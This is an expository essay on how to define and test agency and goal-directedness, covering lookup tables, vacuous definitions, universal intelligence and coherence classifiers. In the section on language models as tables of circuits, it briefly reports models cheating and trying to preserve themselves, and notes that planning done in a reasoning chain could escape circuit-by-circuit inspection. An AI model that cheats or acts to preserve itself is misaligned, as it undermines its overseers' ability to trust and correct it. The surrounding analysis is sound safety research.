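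A thermostat doesn't adapt either when someone rewires its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they say that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't once it is frozen after training. By this reasoning, a table copied from a mouse isn't an agent, but the table and the copying process together may be.

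Adaptation doesn't distinguish every table from the system it copies. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could find out about a change through repeated trials. Its policy over long histories would then include the adaptation, so after enough trials with the cheese on the left, it would go left. A table that covered all those trials would go left too. If information about the change reaches both systems only through their observations, the same-score proof applies, and the table adapts exactly as well as the mouse. The definition excludes the table only if the table is too small to contain the adaptation, or if the mouse has some other way of finding out about the change.

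| System | Judged by behaviour | Judged by structure | Judged by history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that plans | agent | agent | agent |
| Table copied from that mouse | agent | not an agent | credit goes to the mouse |
| Identical table produced by chance | agent | not an agent | not an agent |

Judging lookup tables by their history can give different verdicts on two tables with exactly the same entries, and no test on the tables themselves could tell them apart. History is therefore a poor guide to what a particular table will do next, though it may be a good guide to what else its maker will produce.

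### Ruling out a table by its size

A length limit is useful only if we know how long a lookup table has to be. Alfred Harwood, who worked on Altair's team, calculated a minimum length in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025).

Suppose a black box seems to add 1 to any number, and someone has tested it on 100 inputs, each a billion bits long. A table listing all 100 inputs and their outputs in full needs at least 200 billion bits. A program that adds 1 is short, and its length doesn't depend on how many inputs are tested.

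The table can be made smaller by replacing each string with a short codeword and adding a decoder that turns codewords back into strings. Let *m* be the total number of entries, counting inputs and outputs separately. Let *n*<sub>i</sub> be the number of times string *i* appears, and *l*<sub>i</sub> the length of its codeword. A program can read the codewords without separators between them only if

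Σ 2<sup>−l<sub>i</sub></sup> ≤ 1

Under this constraint, the total length Σ *n*<sub>i</sub>*l*<sub>i</sub> is smallest when *l*<sub>i</sub> = log<sub>2</sub>(*m*/*n*<sub>i</sub>), which gives the shortest codewords to the commonest strings. The smallest possible table therefore has length

*L*<sub>min</sub> = Σ *n*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*m*/*n*<sub>i</sub>)

With 200 different strings this is 200 × log<sub>2</sub> 200, or about 1,530 bits. The result is so far below 200 billion because the formula leaves out the decoder. If the inputs have no pattern, the decoder has to contain them, which takes about 100 billion bits. It could avoid storing the outputs too by adding 1 to each input, but then it would be computing the function that the table was supposed to look up.

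The bound is still valid because including the decoder could only make the table longer. Harwood's example is a program of a million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, *L*<sub>min</sub> reaches a million bits at about 63,000 entries. So once the program has given about 31,500 correct answers, it can't be a lookup table.

Harwood's definition requires a table to store a representation of every input, which many ordinary tables don't do. For example, Yudkowsky mentions a multiplication table for the numbers from 1 to 100, which has 10,000 entries, each looked up by its position. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese in ten trials, Harwood's formula gives a minimum of about 28,600 bits, but a list of the 2,046 moves in a fixed order would do the same job with one bit per move. A program shorter than 28,600 bits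 could therefore still be a table in the everyday sense.

One commenter suggested using the number of different outputs instead, and Harwood agreed that this was the right limit for ruling out tables anywhere in the program. But it doesn't help much with agents that have few actions. For the mouse, which has only two outputs, it would rule out almost nothing.

### Where a compressed table ends and a program begins

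Commenters also objected that once compression is allowed, there is no clear line between a table and a program. Some programs, for example, reduce a number to its last digit and then look up the answer in a ten-row table. One commenter said that for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table.

Harwood accepted that there is a spectrum but thought that tables are still distinctive because you can point to the row for a particular input, even if the entries are compressed. The program that starts by finding the last digit has no such rows, because it treats infinitely many numbers alike. Harwood counted it as computing the function, since its first step captures something true about the function as a whole.

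The commenter still wanted to know why the difference mattered if the inputs and outputs were the same. Harwood replied that they usually can't be the same everywhere. If there are more possible inputs than rows in a finite table, the table must go wrong on at least one of them. People don't contain a representation of everything they could see, and there are more possible sentences than a language model could store. In such cases a difference in structure eventually leads to a difference in behaviour, so knowing the structure helps to predict what a system will do in untested situations.

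Harwood conceded that there isn't much of a distinction left if the table covers every possible input, which is the case the same-score proof describes. So this is a good argument for caring about structure in systems that people can build, but it doesn't settle whether Block's machine is intelligent. The commenter thought that a program's algorithm usually matters more than whether it uses a table. Harwood found that fair and saw no real disagreement between them.

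### Tables that run out of rows

Altair also suggested excluding tables by testing policies in more and more environments until the tables run out of rows. A later theorem makes this precise for finite automata.

The theorem assumes a series of finite environments, each of which contains the one before and has a finite set of goals. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over all pairs of goals and starting states. Its robustness is how fast that sum grows as the environments get bigger. Each policy is a finite automaton that reads the goal and the history as a string of symbols and outputs an action. A lookup table is a finite list of strings with an action for each, plus one default action for all other strings.

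However big a finite lookup table is, it is eventually no more robust than a constant policy. The proof starts from the fact that the table covers only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state. For all the others, it takes its default action at every step, so in the long run its performance can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes that action.

A policy that is more robust than every constant policy can't be a table, so it must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many strings. An automaton has only finitely many states, so it can handle infinitely many strings only by going round a loop of states. Strings that lead to different actions end in different states, and the proof shows that the automaton must contain at least two separate loops, one for each action.

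Behaviour does imply structure here, but very little of it. A machine that goes left whenever the last symbol it read was 0, and right whenever it was 1, already has both loops. It has no world model or planner, and only applies the rule on the two-line card for ever. The theorem also does not cover environments in which some constant policy is optimal. Its main value is that it gives a reason, rather than an intuition, for treating large tables as poor agents, because outside their rows their actions do not depend on what they observe.

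### Language models as tables of circuits

Language models are much too small to be lookup tables of whole conversations. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. By Harwood's formula, about 200 billion correct answers to different prompts, each with a different reply, would rule out a table of that size. There are 10<sup>94</sup> possible histories of 20 tokens, so 200 billion is a tiny fraction of them.

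*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (March 2026) proposes that a language model is a lookup table whose entries are small programs instead of replies. On this view, a model contains a huge collection of circuits that each do a few steps of computation. The circuits share parameters, and one circuit's output can be another's input. Some quick, shallow process selects which circuit to use. The post offers this to explain why the models of early 2026 did not relentlessly pursue goals, although in 2019 its author would have expected that of anything so capable.

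The evidence is mostly informal observation. Models working on a hard problem often seemed to try one strategy after another, without using the details of one failure to improve the next attempt. When they cheated or tried to preserve themselves, they seemed to be taking an opportunity rather than following a long plan. But all of this is behaviour, and a bad planner might behave the same way. Supporting a claim about structure would require finding the circuits and the process that selects them.

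The post draws an optimistic conclusion about safety. Its author offers an "extremely speculative" guess that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. If so, thorough training might check nearly all of them and remove the bad ones. A table of conversations would have far too many rows for this to work.

Commenters pointed out that simple circuits can be combined into almost any program, so a collection of harmless circuits could still do something harmful. Another commenter compared models to people, who can achieve a lot by combining thoughts that may each come from fairly crude mechanisms. The post's author had a similar worry about models that reason at length before answering. Each step can use the results of earlier ones, so a long chain of reasoning allows far more computation than any single circuit, and the author was unsure how much of the post's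 account would still apply to such models. If the planning takes place in the chain, someone who inspected the circuits one at a time would miss it.

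## Empty definitions that pass all four tests

A definition can give a sensible answer for each of the four test systems and still be nearly empty. Suppose a student proposes that an agent is a system whose action probabilities vary with what it observes. In symbols, there must be two histories *h* and *h*′ and an action *a* such that

π(*a* | *h*) ≠ π(*a* | *h*′)

A constant policy and a uniformly random policy aren't agents, because their action probabilities are the same after every history. A stone that can only stay put isn't one either, because it does so with probability 1 whatever happens. A lookup table has the same action probabilities as the system it copies, so the two get the same answer.

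A doorbell is an agent by this definition, because it rings when someone presses the button and is silent otherwise. A puddle that freezes on cold nights is also an agent.

This definition doesn't mention goals, so meeting it shows only that a system reacts to something. The student could reply that a doorbell is a very simple agent. People who say this about thermostats usually have in mind a goal, such as keeping the room warm.

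### How few policies the tests examine

Suppose a system has *m* actions and its choice depends only on its latest observation, which can take *k* values. A deterministic policy picks one action for each observation, so there are *m*<sup>k</sup> deterministic policies, of which only *m* are constant.

| World | Observations (*k*) | Actions (*m*) | Deterministic policies | Constant policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
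| One trial in the cheese maze | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A toy world with ten states | 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 4 |
| A taxi game | 500 | 6 | about 10<sup>389</sup> | 6 |

The other three tests add little coverage. The uniformly random policy adds one policy, lookup tables repeat policies already counted, and the stone belongs to a different world in which *m* is 1. The constant test covers half of all deterministic policies in the cheese maze but almost none in the taxi game, so the maze makes the check look more thorough than it is.

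The student's definition accepts every deterministic policy that isn't constant. In the ten-state world that is 99.9996% of them.

A meaningless definition has a fair chance of passing all four tests. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each policy and calls the policy an agent if the coin lands heads. With two actions, the definition passes if four tosses land tails: one for each constant policy, one for the uniformly random policy and one for the stone. The lookup table has the same policy as the system it copies, so it automatically gets the same verdict. The chance of passing is therefore 1 in 16, however many observations there are.

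### Patches

A student who knows the tests can also reach an empty definition by repairing a vacuous one. "An agent maximises some utility function" accepts the twitching machine, so the student changes it to "an agent maximises some utility function, except when it always twitches". Every deterministic policy maximises some utility function, so the utility condition excludes none of them. The patched definition therefore accepts every deterministic policy except the constant ones, as the doorbell definition does.

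Rohin Shah came across this patch while defending the example of the twitching robot. He claimed that for any reasonable process that chooses actions by a goal, one could construct a goal that makes it always twitch. He included the word "reasonable" to exclude a process that maximises expected utility unless this would mean always twitching, in which case it does something else. The trick is obvious in that form but harder to notice when the exception has a respectable name, such as "non-degenerate".

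One way to find an empty definition is to delete a clause, as hardware engineers do, and check whether any verdict changes. If removing "maximises some utility function" changes no verdict on any deterministic policy, the exception alone determines those verdicts.

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, starts from a theory that explains goals by two features of behaviour. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches it from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances. A falcon hunting in a field has both features, while a doorbell has neither, because it has only one route to ringing and can't compensate for a broken wire. Because it excludes the doorbell, this theory is already much better than the student's.

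Defining a system's goal by what the system would have achieved can fail when it never reaches that goal. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. Under such a definition, the cat's goal was to catch a mouse if it would have caught one that came out. But suppose the cat's owner would have arrived with salmon at that same moment, and the cat would have gone for the salmon instead. The condition is then false, although the cat was waiting for a mouse.

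A defender can add that the cat must keep the same state of mind for long enough. This handles the salmon case, but not the case of a bird of prey that always misses slightly and wounds its prey instead of killing it. The bird's state of mind never changes, and it behaves exactly as if it wanted to wound.

The next repair is to require that there be no obstacles. Tugby argues that nobody can list every possible obstacle, but if an obstacle is defined as whatever prevents the catch, the condition becomes "the cat would catch the mouse unless something made it not catch the mouse", which is equally true of a stone.

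Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that every such analysis must fail, but suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains what a system would do, instead of defining it by that behavior. This may be right, but it gives researchers nothing to calculate. A proposal from the related debate about dispositions, such as fragility, looks more useful. It requires the right response in a suitable proportion of cases, so a cat that is occasionally distracted by salmon would still count as goal-directed. But someone has to decide which cases count and how heavily, and Tugby notes that critics have raised a triviality worry about this version too.

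### Goals about a recording

MEG's target variables are supposed to exclude the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it does not change MEG. So if the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three utility functions matter: one that is higher when the mouse gets the cheese, one that is higher when it doesn't, and one that is the same either way.

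Now suppose the mouse runs ten trials while a camera records where the cheese was and which way the mouse went. A researcher bars goals about actions and allows only goals about the final state of the world. But the recording is part of that state. For any deterministic policy π, the researcher can define

*U*(*s*) = 1 if every move on the recording is the one π would have made, and 0 otherwise

The policy π always scores 1, and every other deterministic policy scores less on average. Over ten trials there are 2<sup>2046</sup> deterministic policies, or about 10<sup>616</sup>. Each of them, including the mouse's policy of always going left, is the single best policy for some goal of this kind.

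So the definition passes all four tests in a maze without a camera, but every deterministic policy meets it once a camera is installed, even though the camera has no effect on the mouse. In real places, footprints and computer logs also record what happened. For this reason, Shah doubted that limiting utility to states of the world would be enough, unless those states were described coarsely enough to include only features that people care about.

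A recording can empty even a condition that some policies clearly fail. In the discussion of *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a commenter, apparently John Wentworth, proposed a check for long-term goals. It assigns a value to each state, allows no rewards along the way, and requires every move to lead to the most valuable state within reach. Consider a policy that always leaves room A for room B and always leaves B for A, when it could have stayed in either. B would have to be worth more than A, and A more than B, so no values fit. (Giving both rooms the same value would fit any policy, which is why the check also needs a rule against indifference.)

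If the state includes a record of the rooms visited, the contradiction disappears. Over two moves, the history "A, B, A" can have value 1 and every other history value 0. Both moves then lead towards the most valuable state, and the policy passes.

Estimating a system's capabilities can leave a researcher similar freedom. If a researcher using the measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* inferred a model's capabilities from its performance on the task being scored, every system that beat random play would score 1. The paper prevents this by estimating capabilities from separate subtasks, and a score above 1 shows that the estimate was too low.

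### The choice of programming language

Another way to limit goals or environments is to favour simple ones, but that requires a language in which to measure simplicity. The best-studied example is a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, score a policy π by how well it does in every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

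*V*(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen reference machine. Choosing the machine amounts to choosing a programming language. Each extra bit of *K*(μ) halves the environment's weight.

The resulting ranking looks sensible. Legg and Hutter put the uniformly random policy at the bottom, at least among policies that aren't designed to fail. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a basic program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation, because the basic program can learn a little in almost any environment and Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, and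 says its main difficulty is that nobody can compute it.

Switching to another reference machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. This does little harm to sequence prediction, but it can greatly change a policy's intelligence score. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy and any margin, however small, some reference machine puts the policy within that margin of the highest possible score. They point out that this holds even for the policy "do nothing".

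One of their simpler constructions gives 99% of the weight to a single environment and shares the remaining 1% among all the others in the usual proportions. The favoured environment gives full reward forever if the first action is to do nothing, and no reward ever otherwise. An idle policy therefore scores at least 0.99, while an AIXI built for an ordinary machine scores at most 0.01 if it starts by doing something. The rules allow this because they require only that every computable environment have some weight.

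The constant test would catch this case, since idling is a constant policy. It would miss the same trick in favour of a doorbell. Let the favoured environment press the button or not at each step, on the toss of a fair coin. It pays full reward as long as the system has rung exactly when it should, and nothing after the first mistake. If each step's reward counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before, the scores are:

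| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Doorbell | at least 0.99 |
| Constant | at most 0.06 |
| Uniformly random | at most 0.06 |

The constant and random policies have a 50% chance of making a mistake at every step, so their expected reward in the favoured environment is only 0.05/1.05, or about 5%, of the maximum possible. A table copied from the doorbell scores the same as the doorbell, and a stone with one action has only one possible policy, so there is no other policy for it to outscore. This version of universal intelligence therefore passes all four tests, even though it ranks a doorbell close to AIXI.

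Leike and Hutter use a subtler construction for their general proof. As long as the system follows the favoured policy, it sees and earns what it would have under the ordinary weights. If it departs from the policy, it very probably earns no further reward, so departing is worthwhile only if the policy's expected reward has fallen below a small threshold ε.

Allowing only reference machines that can imitate an ordinary one with a short translating program doesn't help much. The rigged machine can run any ordinary program with only log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. For an ordinary machine to imitate the rigged one, the length of the translating program depends mainly on the length of a program for the favoured policy, and a doorbell's program is short. Seven extra bits might lead a predictor to make a few more mistakes, but they can divide an environment's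 weight by 128.

Leike and Hutter also found that Pareto optimality is an empty condition. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this condition, but the 2015 paper proves that every policy meets it across all computable environments. Given any policy and a rival, some environment leads to a point where the two differ and then rewards only the first policy's choice. Applying the constant test in 2002, by checking whether an idle policy was Pareto optimal, would have revealed the problem.

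Researchers have looked for a principled way to choose the machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the required ranking doesn't exist. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proposes a symmetry condition under which an agent that treats every reward as a punishment and every punishment as a reward gets minus the original agent's score. Swapping rewards and punishments doesn't change a policy that ignores rewards, such as a constant policy, a random policy or a doorbell, so its score must equal minus itself and is therefore 0.

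Symmetry still leaves plenty of freedom in choosing a machine. A symmetric machine could give chess a very short program, provided it did the same for chess with the rewards reversed. The 2021 paper suggests that this freedom might be an advantage, because one could choose a machine to measure chess intelligence. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry as a possible desirable property of a machine, and describes such properties in general as elusive.

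*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends that everyone settle on one machine for prediction as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because they expect others to. Doing the same for intelligence would at least stop a researcher from picking the machine after seeing the policy, but it would not show that the agreed machine was a good one.

### One entry away from constant

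In the ten-state world, 120 policies are constant except for one entry. The doorbell definition counts all 120 as agents, but none of the four constant policies.

Any yes-or-no definition that excludes constant policies and includes cheese-seekers must have an abrupt change of this kind. If we take a mouse that always goes left and correct its responses one at a time until it always goes to the cheese, one of those corrections must move it from excluded to included. The doorbell definition's fault is that the first correction already does this.

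A score can rise gradually instead. Suppose a mouse can smell ten equally likely scents, five of which mean that the cheese is on the left and five that it is on the right. A mouse that always goes left is already correct for the first five. As it learns the others, its MEG for getting the cheese rises slowly at first:

| Right-hand scents the mouse gets right | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
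| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.69 |

Changing one entry can still make MEG jump if that entry determines where a system spends its time, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose a mouse chooses between two doors. Behind the left door are 100 cheese trials in which it always goes to the cheese, and behind the right door are 100 in which it tosses a coin. A mouse that chooses the left door scores about 69. Changing only its choice of door lowers the score to 0, even though it would still always go to the cheese if someone put it behind the left door.

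### Drawing policies at random

If the doorbell were added as a fifth test, someone could still build an empty definition that passed all five. Legg and Hutter discuss the same problem with randomness. If people defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They conclude that a definition should be separate from the test for it, and that tests will always be imperfect. A supervisor can still make the tests harder to anticipate by generating cases instead of keeping a list.

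The simplest method is to draw policies at random and measure what share meets the definition. Joar Skalse asks similar questions about reward functions. Under the doorbell definition, 100 random policies in the ten-state world would almost certainly all count as agents. No theory gives the correct share, but most random policies in a large world aren't directed at anything, so a share near 100% is a bad sign. It means less in a world as small as the cheese maze, where half of random policies are directed at something.

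*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* uses random draws in its definition, which takes the ratio of how often a policy is the best one for a random reward function to how often it comes up when policies are drawn directly. Because this ratio averages 1, at most a tenth of all policies can have a ratio of 10 or more. Requiring a ratio of at least 10 for agency therefore keeps the definition from admitting almost everything.

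Calculating the ratio directly would take too many draws, so the study trains a classifier to predict which method produced each policy. If half the examples come from each method and the classifier assigns probability *p* to a policy having come from a reward function, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

The study generated 10,000 worlds with ten states and four actions. Each action led to a definite next state, and every state had at least one action that left it unchanged. Each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.9. Half the worlds got an optimal policy for a random set of rewards, and half got a randomly drawn policy. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was how often they stayed in the same state. Optimal policies stayed less often and passed through states with more exits. A small neural network was no better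 at telling the policies apart than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

This fits the idea that goal-directed systems keep their options open, but it depends on the kind of world. The study also solved for 10,000 random reward functions in less structured worlds, with random transition probabilities, and the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. The study describes the policies as roughly uniformly distributed. If so, every policy in these worlds has a ratio near 1, and the measure can't distinguish between policies.

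I would treat that result cautiously. If these worlds also had ten states and four actions, 10,000 draws would cover less than 1% of the policies. Even if half the policies had a ratio of 2 and the other half a ratio of 0, the most frequently drawn policy would probably appear only two or three times.

### Changes that shouldn't matter, and changes that should

A low share doesn't prove that a definition is sound. Very few policies score highly on the version of universal intelligence that rates doorbells highly, so random draws would not reveal its flaw. Changing the reference machine would, because the doorbell's score would fall sharply. Installing a camera likewise reveals the flaw in the definition that allows goals about recordings.

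Even the units of reward can change a measure's result. MacDermott and colleagues considered a simpler version of their measure, MEG. It plugs a utility function directly into a standard formula for predicting behaviour. With cheese worth 1 and no cheese worth −1, the formula gave the cheese-seeking mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling both values raised this to −0.018. The mouse would have seemed more strongly directed at cheese just because the units had changed, a fault that MEG itself doesn't have.

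A definition that accepts everything passes every test of this kind, since no change can alter its verdict. It therefore helps to add changes that ought to alter the verdict. Arghal and colleagues found that rotating a grid made no significant difference to their language model, but its share of optimal moves fell roughly linearly as the goal got further away, up to about 20 steps. In their mazes without loops, a uniformly random policy would do equally badly at any distance.

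The most precise version of this uses two systems that differ in one relevant feature, with the expected ranking written down in advance. For the student's definition, one could compare the doorbell with a porter who watches the same button, presses the same buzzer, and fetches a handbell if the buzzer breaks. They behave identically while the buzzer works, but only the porter is persistent in Tugby's sense, so the porter should rank higher. Both count as agents under the student's definition, which provides no way to rank them.

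Xu and Rivera used tests like these on a harder problem, the taxi game. They trained 50 policies on rewards spread across all the states and 50 on rewards in only 1% of them, then trained classifiers that told the two groups apart well. The post *Measuring Coherence and Goal Directedness in RL Policies*, from the same project, reported that the classifiers also gave the expected answers on new policies, but the later paper calls the results of these tests inconclusive.

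They also tried the approach on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, comparing copies trained on every token of a text with copies trained on one token chosen at random. A classifier using the models' internal activations correctly ordered models trained on a second set of maths problems, placing copies trained on ten tokens between the other two groups. This is good evidence that the classifier can detect how sparse a training signal was, but the experiment doesn't test whether sparse training makes a model more goal-directed.

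The taxi policies show more clearly what had gone wrong. In one test, Xu and Rivera altered trained policies so that the taxi moved in about half the states where it had stayed put. The classifier that separated reward-trained policies from random ones rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. In another test, they swapped north with south and east with west, but left the taxi staying put wherever it had before. The ratings didn't change. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often a policy stayed put, which has nothing to do with reaching a passenger.
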